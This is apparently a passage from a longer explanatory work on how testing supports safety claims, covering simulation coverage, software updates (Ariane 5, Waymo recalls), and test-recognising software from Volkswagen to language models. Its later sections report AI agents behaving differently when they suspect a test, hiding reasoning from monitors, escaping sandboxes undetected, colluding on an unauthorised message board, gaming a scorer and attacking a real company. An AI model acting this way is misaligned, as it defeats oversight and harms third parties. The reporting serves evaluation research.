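Engineers can measure test coverage in conventional software by counting the statements or decisions that their tests exercise. Sifakis (2026), in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, explains that activating every part of a neural network would not show that the tests had covered every situation that matters. Engineers also have to consider combinations of road layout, traffic and weather. Sifakis told Xiao that driving involves about 15 kinds of manoeuvre, and that engineers can check each one separately but must also check them in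 combination. Fifteen manoeuvres make 210 ordered pairs, not counting variations in road or traffic.

Testers could run far fewer tests if passing a hard one guaranteed that the software would pass easier ones. *Rigorous Simulation-based Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2024) relied on this idea to choose critical tests, which exposed major defects in four open autopilots. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025) found that most of eight open autopilots were not this consistent, and some could pass a difficult test but fail an easier version of it. The critical tests can still expose defects, but passing them is weaker evidence that the software would handle the cases left out. The 2025 paper also warns against tests so extreme that no car could pass them, because they make good software look unsafe.

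*Assessing behaviour coverage in a multi-agent system simulation for autonomous vehicle testing* (2025) lists partial measures of coverage, including coverage of scenarios, situations and requirements. A team can use these to find gaps in its tests, but a high score reflects only the situations on the list and cannot be converted into a failure rate.

Developers reply that road driving alone can't cover rare dangers either. PlusAI (2025), which develops self-driving lorries, argues that it would take billions of miles to encounter enough dangers such as debris around a blind curve or a sudden white-out. Waymo reports tens of billions of simulated miles and uses simulation to find rare events before its cars meet them, but it also writes that "there is no substitute for actual fully autonomous miles". According to Leftlane News, in 2019 the company judged a simulator first by how well it represented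 the real world and then by its scale.

Sifakis is right that a total of simulated miles cannot establish a failure rate by itself, since extra miles do not test for dangers that the simulator omits. But simulation is valuable for finding faults, as the developers say, because a single simulated crash can expose a fault even if the other miles were unrepresentative.

But Waymo's road record can support an upper bound on its crash rate without a complete theory of coverage, because real traffic includes situations that nobody thought to list. A safety claim based on simulated mileage depends much more on an argument that the simulated scenarios cover those in real traffic.

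Developers can use their fleets to measure how often dangerous situations occur. If a sharp cut-in happens once in 10,000 trips, a fleet that makes 70,000 trips a day will record about 210 in a month, enough to estimate their frequency to within about 14%. The simulator then has to estimate only how often the car crashes when someone cuts in, although the reality gap still affects that estimate.

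This approach does not work for situations that the fleet has never met. By the 3/n rule, a situation that never came up in 271 million miles of driving could still occur once every 90 million miles, about as often as human drivers cause a death.

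## Does old evidence still count after the software changes?

Waymo's 271 million driverless miles come from many versions of its software, most of which the company has since replaced. Strictly, a run without failures is evidence only about the version that produced it, because changing one line can make a working program fail every time. But most updates leave most behaviour unchanged, so treating every update as a new program would discard nearly everything a company has learned.

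Updating the software can make an old record misleading because it changes which situations the software fails in, which is f(x) in the formula for the failure rate. Moving the same software to a new city or rocket can also make the record misleading because it changes how often each situation occurs, which is p(x).

### Why the Remote Agent team stopped fixing faults

Through 1998, engineers testing NASA's Remote Agent corrected the faults they found. From January 1999, with the flight approaching, they had to present each proposed change, line by line, to a board of senior project members. Nayak and colleagues report that the board rejected 18 of 66 requests, including six of the last ten.

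Each repair changed a program that had already passed several rounds of tests, and the team no longer had time to repeat them all. The board could fly the corrected program with little evidence that it still worked, or fly the tested one and work around the fault. It often chose the workaround. For example, the engineers designed the two-day scenario to avoid the combinations of goals that made the planner run out of time.

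For the same reason, managers did not send the repair for the deadlock that had stopped Remote Agent in flight. The team had tested that repair only overnight. Managers also judged from the ground tests that the deadlock was very unlikely to recur during the six-hour scenario that followed, and the team had a procedure for meeting most of its objectives if the deadlock did recur.

The risk of leaving the fault in place is hard to estimate. One deadlock in about 320 hours of ground tests and flight implies a 2% chance of another in six hours, while one in the 20 hours of flight alone implies about 26%. The repaired program had run for less than ten hours, and even ten hours without a failure would support only the claim that it fails less than about once every four hours. That estimate is too pessimistic for a small repair because it treats the repaired program as entirely new, but no better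 one was available.

### When to freeze and when to repair

Suppose a lander has a known fault with a 0.1% chance of destroying it, and a late repair has a 1% chance of introducing a different fatal fault. The repair is ten times as likely to destroy the lander as the fault it fixes, so the team should leave the fault alone.

The calculation is different for a robotaxi company. Suppose its cars make 70,000 trips a day and a known fault spoils one trip in 10,000, or seven a day. A repair has a 10% chance of introducing a worse fault that spoils one trip in 1,000. If the company tries the repair on 1% of its cars for a week, those cars make 4,900 trips. The worse fault, if present, would spoil about five of them, so the trial would add about half a spoiled trip on average, whereas waiting another week to release the repair would let the known fault spoil 49.

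The company can accept a much riskier repair because a staged rollout limits the damage and a rollback stops it. This works only if someone notices the new fault and each failure is tolerable. If failures kill people, the company should keep the cars out of the situation that causes them until it has thoroughly tested a repair.

Freezing the software can also be the wrong policy in space. Starliner's engineers had little time to test the correction they sent up shortly before landing, but without it the spacecraft would certainly have used the wrong thruster table.

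### Predicting reliability from past repairs

Reliability growth models are designed to use evidence from earlier versions. Testers run a program until it fails, repair it and run it again, recording how long each failure takes to appear. If these times grow steadily longer, the model extends the trend to predict the failure rate of the latest version, which may have run very little.

Butler and Finelli applied such a model to an experiment by Nagel and Skrivan. In one program, the first fault caused a failure on 98% of inputs and the sixth on 0.08%. The best-fitting line for the *k*th fault was

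ln(probability of failure per input) = 0.2358 − 1.415k

Each fault therefore strikes about a quarter as often as the one before it, and takes about four times as long to find. The table shows the waits for a program that reads ten inputs a second and is tested at normal speed:

| Fault | Probability of failure per input | Average wait before it appears |
|---|---|---|
| 6th (measured) | 0.00077 | 2 minutes |
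| 7th (predicted) | 0.000063 | 26 minutes |
| 15th (predicted) | 8 × 10^-10 | 4 years |
| 23rd (predicted) | 9 × 10^-15 | 340,000 years |

The model predicts that the program will reach Butler and Finelli's target, one failure in a billion ten-hour missions, once testers have removed 23 faults, but the last of them would take about 340,000 years to appear. For the experiment's other five programs, the wait for the last fault ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years. Even if the first program read only one input a minute, and testers ran it 1,000 times faster than in use, they would wait 42 years for the last fault they needed to remove.

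The model is more useful for modest targets. If an app is allowed to fail once in 10,000 requests, this trend predicts that removing six faults is enough, and testers could check the prediction within hours.

Even then, the trend describes the average repair, which may differ from the latest one. In the measured data, the third fault occurred 41 times less often than the second, but the fourth occurred only a fifth less often than the third. A repair can also add a fault, and a model that assumes steady improvement will not reflect it until the program fails again.

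### Ariane 5: old software in a new rocket

The first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course and broke up on 4 June 1996, about 40 seconds after its flight sequence began. The inquiry board, chaired by Jacques-Louis Lions, traced the loss to software carried over almost unchanged from Ariane 4, where it had worked well.

The software ran in the unit that measured the rocket's position and movement. It converted a number related to horizontal speed into a format that cannot hold values above 32,767. Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed five times as fast as Ariane 4, so the number grew too large and the unit shut down. The backup unit ran the same software and had failed the same way a moment earlier. The main computer then treated an error report from the failed unit as flight data and swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go.

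The programmers had found seven conversions that could overflow. They protected four and left three unprotected to save computing time. They thought those three values were physically limited or had a large safety margin, which was true for Ariane 4.

The fault was always in the program, but the situation that triggers it never occurred on Ariane 4, so in the notation above, f(x) was 1 and p(x) was 0. Three thousand failure-free Ariane 4 flights would have supported a failure rate below one in 1,000 for that rocket without exposing this fault.

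A reluctance to change working code contributed to the loss. The calculation that failed served no purpose after Ariane 5 lifted off. On Ariane 4, it kept running after liftoff so that engineers could quickly restart an interrupted countdown. The board presumed that the developers had kept it because they thought it unwise to change software that worked. The developers had also agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification, and the full-system simulations used a stand-in for the unit. After the accident, simulations with the real software and trajectory reproduced the failure.

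### A fault that arrived with an update

Waymo's school-bus recall shows the opposite problem, in which the software changed while the streets stayed the same. American drivers must generally stop for a school bus with flashing red lights or an extended stop arm. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped or slowed, then drove on while children could still be crossing.

In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo describes a fault that arose after a software update. Its cars already had a feature that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. With the new predictions, the software could classify a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car could then move off. Waymo reports that this happened only from that release onwards, so the approximately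 50 million driverless miles its cars had driven by the end of 2024 could not have exposed the fault.

Live use exposed the fault quickly. The release reached most of the fleet in mid-September, and Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September. In October, engineers investigating a rise in such cases found the cause. Between 5 and 17 November, Waymo gradually installed an update that prioritized staying still for the bus over getting out of its way. The company filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles on 10 December. It knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

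Waymo believed that the update had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The school district in Austin, Texas, did not agree that the problem was solved. Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* quotes a letter that lists 19 violations, five of them after Waymo wrote on 5 November to reassure the district about its updates. Those five are weak evidence against the update, because some cars did not receive it until 17 November.

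Later violations are harder to dismiss. Ekbatani (2026) reports in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* that the district's count had reached 24 by mid-January. One of these cases had a different immediate cause, which the National Transportation Safety Board describes in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On 12 January, an empty Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for a bus in Austin. It asked a remote assistant in Michigan whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers also passed the bus illegally. The board has not yet determined the probable cause, but this violation could have happened even if the update worked exactly as intended.

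In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the repair was adequate. Most of the violations it had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the update, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

That proves the violations continued after the update, but not that the update had no effect. The fault was on the road for only about two months before the repair, and the period afterwards was probably much longer. If there were 20 violations in those two months and 30 in the next eight, most would have followed the update, yet the monthly rate would have fallen by more than 60%. The public cannot calculate the actual change because the total is hidden, as Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) points out. Waymo says it has received no citations since March,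 which is encouraging, but a car can pass a bus without being cited, as happened in the first known case.

### Restricting the car instead of repairing it

The same question about old evidence applies to three later recalls. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) and *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) cover the first two, and Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026) covers the third.

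| Recall | What the cars did | Waymo's response |
|---|---|---|
| Flooded roads, May 2026 | Slowed but might not stop for deep water on faster roads | Kept cars away from places and times with a high risk of flooding |
| Freeway construction, July 2026 | Drove at speed into construction zones | Suspended freeway driving, updated the software, then resumed on 25 June |
| Closed freeway lanes, November 2026 | Entered closed lanes 11 times between 1 October and 9 November | Stopped freeway driving while it works on a repair |

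The school-bus fault came with a single release, but the flooding and construction recalls cover software dating back to March 2022. Four years of updates had not removed those two weaknesses. The construction problem did not show up sooner despite the long record, probably because the cars had done little freeway driving.

The June update was meant to help cars recognise construction zones and slow down in them. More cars entered closed lanes that autumn, and California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways starting 11 November, citing "recurring incursions" despite earlier corrective action (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Nobody was hurt in the closed-lane incidents. The autumn incidents may not share a cause with the earlier ones, but the weeks without incidents after a repair were clearly weak evidence that the problem had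 gone.

Keeping cars off freeways needs much less new evidence than a software repair, because it sets p(x) to zero for the dangerous situation and leaves the rest of the driving software unchanged. The Remote Agent team did the same by changing its scenario. But the restriction still has to work. In October 2025, a routing error had already sent a Waymo onto a freeway when the car was not ready to drive on one.

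### Carrying evidence from one version to the next

Developers usually begin with regression testing, which means rerunning old tests on the new version to check that nothing has broken. Each past incident can become a test, replayed in a simulator that reacts to the software. These tests are good at catching known faults that return, but like other debug tests, they don't provide a failure rate.

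Tests of individual parts can also miss faults that arise between parts. In the school-bus case, the feature for clearing the way was old and the prediction method was new, so testing each separately might have found nothing wrong. Simulating whole encounters with school buses would have been more likely to reveal the fault.

A comparison of two versions on ordinary recorded trips can preserve more of the old evidence. As long as the new version makes the same choices as the old one, the recording remains accurate and its real outcome still counts. Only the trips on which the versions differ need new tests. If *d* is the share of such trips, and *r* is how often the new version fails on them,

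new failure rate ≤ old failure rate + d · r

Suppose the versions differ on 1% of trips. If the new version completes 30,000 of these differing trips without failing, the 3/n rule puts *r*, its failure rate on such trips, below one in 10,000. The update then adds at most one failure per million trips overall. Establishing a bound this low from scratch would take 3 million trips without a failure.

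The calculation is more useful for small changes, since halving *d* halves the number of tests needed for the same result. It is much less useful when developers retrain a neural network, which may alter every choice slightly. Any simulator errors on the trips that differ also affect the result. The calculation covers only situations like those in the recordings, and Ariane 4's recordings would have shown no difference.

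Small updates also make later results easier to interpret. Waymo's school-bus update included other improvements to behaviour around school buses, so if violations fell afterwards, outsiders could not tell which change was responsible.

Statistical models can instead discount old data. A simple method counts each earlier version's miles at a fixed fraction of the next version's. Suppose a company drives 10 million miles on each version and applies a weight of 0.8. The total approaches

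10 + 8 + 6.4 + … = 10 / (1 − 0.8) = 50 million miles

However long the company drives, it never has more than 50 million miles of evidence. It would need a weight above 0.96 to reach the 275 million miles in RAND's test, so whether it can ever pass depends on the weight someone chooses.

Stating how likely an update is to make things worse is more informative. Suppose an assessor is 95% sure that a car meets its safety target, and 99% sure that each update does no harm. After one update, the assessor can still be at least 94% sure. That minimum falls to 75% after 20 updates and 50% after 45, unless new driving restores some of the confidence.

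After a software change, new driving can restore confidence faster when combined with the old evidence than when testing starts again from nothing. In the two-city example by Zhao and colleagues, a clean record in one city greatly reduced the driving needed in the second. The same reasoning should apply to two software versions in one city.

The 99% confidence in each update needs its own evidence. A company could count how many of its past releases introduced a serious fault, including faults that took months to appear. To support 99% confidence in the next release by the 3/n rule, it would need a run of about 300 comparable releases with no such fault, and Waymo's August 2025 release would end that run.

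## What does a simulated test show if the software can recognise it?

Every simulated test depends on the assumption that the software behaves in the test as it would if the situation were real. This assumption can fail even when the simulator gets the physics exactly right, because some other detail may distinguish the test from a real situation, and the software's behaviour may depend on that detail.

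Suppose a simulator always reports the same date, and a delivery robot's program stops for pedestrians only on that date. The robot passes a million simulated crossings. By the 3/n rule, engineers can claim with 95% confidence that it fails at fewer than three crossings in a million. That claim is correct for crossings in the simulator, but on the street the robot fails every time on any other date.

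Let *a* be the software's failure rate when the cue is present and *b* its failure rate when the cue is absent. Passing tests that contain the cue puts an upper limit on *a*, but *b* could still be anything from 0 to 1, however many of these tests the software passes.

To recognise a test in this sense, software only has to behave differently when the cue is present. It doesn't have to understand what a test is, and a neural network can learn this behaviour in training without anyone intending it.

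### Volkswagen's diesel cars

Volkswagen deliberately wrote software that behaved differently when it recognised a test. American regulators measured exhaust gases by running cars on rollers in a laboratory, following a published schedule of speeds. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused the company of fitting diesel cars with software that detected these tests. The software used the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, the running time of the engine and the air pressure. It ran the emission controls in full during a test but cut them back on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. About 11 million cars worldwide had such software.

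In 2013 engineers at West Virginia University, working for the research group International Council on Clean Transportation, exposed the difference by measuring the emissions of three diesel cars on the road with portable equipment. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the American limit and a Passat 5 to 20 times, although both had passed the test on rollers. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit, so the equipment was probably not at fault.

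Real driving involves hills and hard acceleration, so high emissions readings on the road did not prove cheating. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled the cars in December 2014. California's regulator then put repaired cars back on the rollers in the laboratory and repeated one part of the standard drive, and emissions rose as the test went on. Volkswagen admitted the deception in September 2015. A laboratory test could therefore reveal the problem once it no longer resembled the test the software was built to detect.

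### Language models that mention the test

Investigators can search ordinary code for a rule like Volkswagen's, but they can't search a language model this way because it is a neural network. Agents are programs that use these models to carry out long tasks with tools such as a web browser. Developers test them by giving them invented tasks with an opportunity to cheat or do harm. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, so researchers can read it for signs that a model has noticed the test.

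Such signs are now very common. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. In 96% of cases, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend (AISI, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). OpenAI found that remarks about possibly being tested rose from 2% to 20.6% of alignment tests during one stretch of training for its o3 model. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that such remarks by Chinese models rose from almost none to nearly the American level within months.

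A model can mention that it might be in a test and still do what it would have done anyway, so the 96% figure does not show how often behaviour changed. In the worst case, behaviour changes with every mention, and only 120 of 3,000 tests without a failure would be evidence about real use. The upper bound on the failure rate would then rise from 0.1% to 2.5%.

A model that doesn't mention being tested may still have recognised the test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined the internal activity of six models while they read prompts from tests and from ordinary use. In every model, a simple statistical classifier could use this activity to tell the two kinds of prompt apart. Given one of each, it would rank them correctly more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Models may also write down less of their reasoning when they have reason to expect someone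 to read it. OpenAI's agents wrote noticeably less reasoning once researchers told them about a monitor, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

### Does the suspicion change what they do?

Researchers can check whether recognising a test changes the software's behaviour by altering the cue that could reveal the test and keeping the task the same, much as California's regulator did. The results vary by model and by cue.

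Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six did worse in tests than in comparable situations in real use. Harder tests could partly explain this gap, so the researchers also changed what they told the models. Telling them that the task was an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling them what it measured made a large one. Correct and incorrect descriptions of the objective moved the results in opposite directions. For example, an agent that mistakes a safety test for a test of persistence might ignore a warning that it would heed in real use.

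A small experiment on a newer model found a much stronger response. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a task that tempts models to cheat, saying that the task belonged to a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating fell from 34% of runs to 7%, while the previous version, Fable 5.1, barely changed, from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days and the comparison covers one task, so peralice calls it tentative. The line also hints at what the benchmark measures, which fits Hsu and Arnesen's finding that the objective matters more than the word "evaluation". If the result holds up, developers can't assume that a model will be unaffected by such cues just because its predecessor was.

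Other researchers directly alter the model's awareness of the test. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a 2025 talk by Hobbhahn, describes experiments in which removing this awareness increased covert harmful behaviour and inserting it reduced that behaviour. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes an Anthropic report in which suppressing one internal signal of test awareness led to "moderate increases in misaligned behavior". Such interventions may change more than the model's awareness, so the size of the effect is less certain than its direction.

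Some work from 2026 suggests that recognising a test does not always change how a model behaves. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which models' remarks about being in a test had little effect on their behaviour. It also cites a study by Nayan and colleagues, which found that recognising a test and acting on that recognition vary independently. These results are compatible with those that did find a change in behaviour if only some models act on what they notice.

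Developers do not always publish the most useful number, which is how much test awareness changes a system's behaviour. In Anthropic's automated audit of Mythos 5.2, a judge found that internal signs of test awareness had shaped a choice in 43% of the transcripts. But cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company hardly estimated the size or direction of this effect on the model's behaviour.

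If software recognises a simulated test, the results can be too favourable or too harsh. *EvalDetectBench* (2026), which measures how well models detect tests, points out that a model may behave well because someone is testing it, or badly because actions in a simulation have no consequences.

### Making tests harder to recognise

The obvious way to keep a model from recognising a test is to make the simulated tasks more realistic. Ivanov reports building a set of tests that models could not distinguish from real use, and argues that it is acceptable for models to suspect a test during real use if this makes the two indistinguishable. A model that always suspects it is being tested has no reason to behave differently during a test. However, it may still do harm if it treats real people as part of a simulation.

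*Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) found that models told they were serving real users still gave a probability of 15% to 55% that they were in an evaluation. Text in the style of AI researchers raised the probability further. *The safe to dangerous shift is a fundamental problem* argues that to check whether a test is realistic enough, engineers need to know how the model behaves when nobody is testing it. For the most dangerous situations, such as a chance to disable a company's security, they have few real examples for comparison.

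Training a model not to mention tests could make the problem worse. In one OpenAI test that tempted o3 to falsify records, later training reduced misbehaviour from 95.2% of runs to 0.7%. Reasoning about scoring and oversight also fell, from 54.9% to 2.7%. The model may have learned to behave well, or to keep such reasoning out of its written text. OpenAI could not yet tell which.

### Replaying real conversations

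Developers can build tests from records of real use instead of inventing tasks. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took ChatGPT conversations from users who allow their data to be used for this and removed identifying details. They cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages and had a new model write the next reply. An automatic grader then counted various kinds of misbehaviour. Because the conversations were a random sample, the test roughly followed the operational distribution, and the share of bad replies could be used to forecast their rate after release.

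The replayed conversations were about as hard to recognise as real ones. These are the results for GPT-5.2:

| Material | Model labels it a test when asked | Reasoning mentions an alignment test |
|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.4% | 0.018% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.1% | 0.007% |
| Tests for scheming (covertly pursuing other goals) | 99.99% | 26.8% |
| Tests for reward hacking (cheating to get a better score) | 100% | 1.2% |

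When asked, the model could identify nearly every conventional test as a test, but it usually did not mention this while working on the task. Counting how often a model remarks that it is being tested therefore greatly understates how often it can tell.

Williams and colleagues then compared forecast rates of misbehaviour with observed rates. For GPT-5.4, they forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour and revised the forecasts after the model's release, but before looking at the results. Across this release and two earlier ones, predicted and observed rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the observed rate. When a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, the method correctly predicted the direction in 12 of 13 comparable cases, compared with seven for a standard set of difficult prompts.

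The results did not support the researchers' main preregistered hypothesis, that their forecasts would beat the simple assumption that a new model misbehaves as often as the last one. Their forecasts were better for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but no better on average. Many rates had hardly changed between models, which made the simple assumption hard to beat.

The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser for arithmetic and behaves as if it had done a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the observed rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the test setup and the live service. This reality gap remained even though using real conversations had removed most cues that a test was under way.

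Rare failures are a harder problem for replay tests. If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a replay of one million has about a 10% chance of including it. In a service with 100 million conversations a day, the failure would occur ten times a day on average. Old conversations also can't show how people will use abilities that earlier models lacked.

Agents are harder to replay than chatbots because their next step depends on files and services that have changed since the recording. Williams and colleagues had another language model imitate the responses of these files and services, using the original code and records of past responses. A detector that had to pick the real run from a pair chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Without the code and records, it chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time. The test used OpenAI's own coding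 work, for which the researchers had unusually complete records.

Outsiders have no access to such records. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tried the method with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. The forecasts were wrong by a factor of about three on average. Errors were about 37 times larger for the six kinds of misbehaviour most closely tied to agents' work than for the rest. Public chat records can therefore help outsiders check chatbots but are a poor basis for judging agents.

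### Watching what happens in use

Developers can also compare test results with monitored use, as the West Virginia engineers compared results on the road with results on the rollers. OpenAI is starting to track the gap between the two, according to Hsu and Arnesen. The comparison works only if monitors notice misbehaviour, and Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make this possible are weakening.

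In one of AISI's experiments, researchers told models to escape from a simulated sandbox, an environment meant to isolate them, while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the least protected sandbox, 45% of the attempts that Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with under 15% for earlier models, 凤凰网科技 reports. The model refused in 64% of runs, so undetected escapes occurred in about 16% of runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complex actions.

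A model can also use monitoring as a cue that its behaviour may be checked. A model that behaves well only where it expects a check would look safe in every record the company keeps. Reasoning about oversight seems rare in ordinary use. OpenAI confirmed such reasoning in about 0.03% of the ChatGPT replies it sampled, though that figure includes only reasoning the models wrote down.

A limited release produces real behaviour while exposing few people to it. It can still mislead if developers measure the wrong thing, as when users' ratings favoured OpenAI's sycophantic ChatGPT update. It can also miss behaviour that depends on a cue absent from the trial. For example, a trial in which an agent handles small purchases honestly for 1% of customers does not show how it would behave if it controlled a company's accounts.

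Some harm occurs before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the finished model is too late, so outside testers should work inside the company with the same access as its employees. Apollo stands to benefit from the proposal because it is trying to become such a tester, but its main example was serious.

### Simulated tests with real victims

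In July 2026, OpenAI agents working on a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a real company that hosts AI models. METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigated with help from Redwood Research, a safety research group. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart communicated through an unauthorised message board. The Spanish-language summary, *Investigación sobre el incidente de piratería informática de OpenAI/Hugging Face*, says that about 700 of them joined the attack.

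The agents already had a way to cheat on the test. METR found that they seemed mainly to want to learn how the evaluation was scored, and they spent days trying to get the scoring system to accept their cheating. They also attacked a real company to do better on this artificial exercise.

METR's account of the agents' motives is less certain than its account of their actions. Its investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices and focused on one week of activity. They could not run the model most involved, and they relied heavily on OpenAI's models to read the records. Readers discussing *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* on the forum LessWrong objected to these limits and to OpenAI's power to remove material from the report.

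AISI had a similar incident the same month while testing an earlier Anthropic model, Claude Mythos 5, which the researchers had deliberately given internet access. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

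In the most serious run, the model reasoned that the people it was targeting were simulated. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulation and found that the model often reached this conclusion on invalid grounds. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results. The researchers therefore advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model reasons that the situation is simulated.

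Newer models behaved better in follow-up tests. Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains this, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Repeating the same simulated tests can't settle the question, because a model that recognised them once would probably recognise them again.

AISI paused its riskiest cybersecurity tests after the incident. By October it had restricted internet access, reviewed the tests' design and begun monitoring them as they ran, and it resumed most of its work, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Its researchers now want test environments that prevent harm even when the model behaves unexpectedly.
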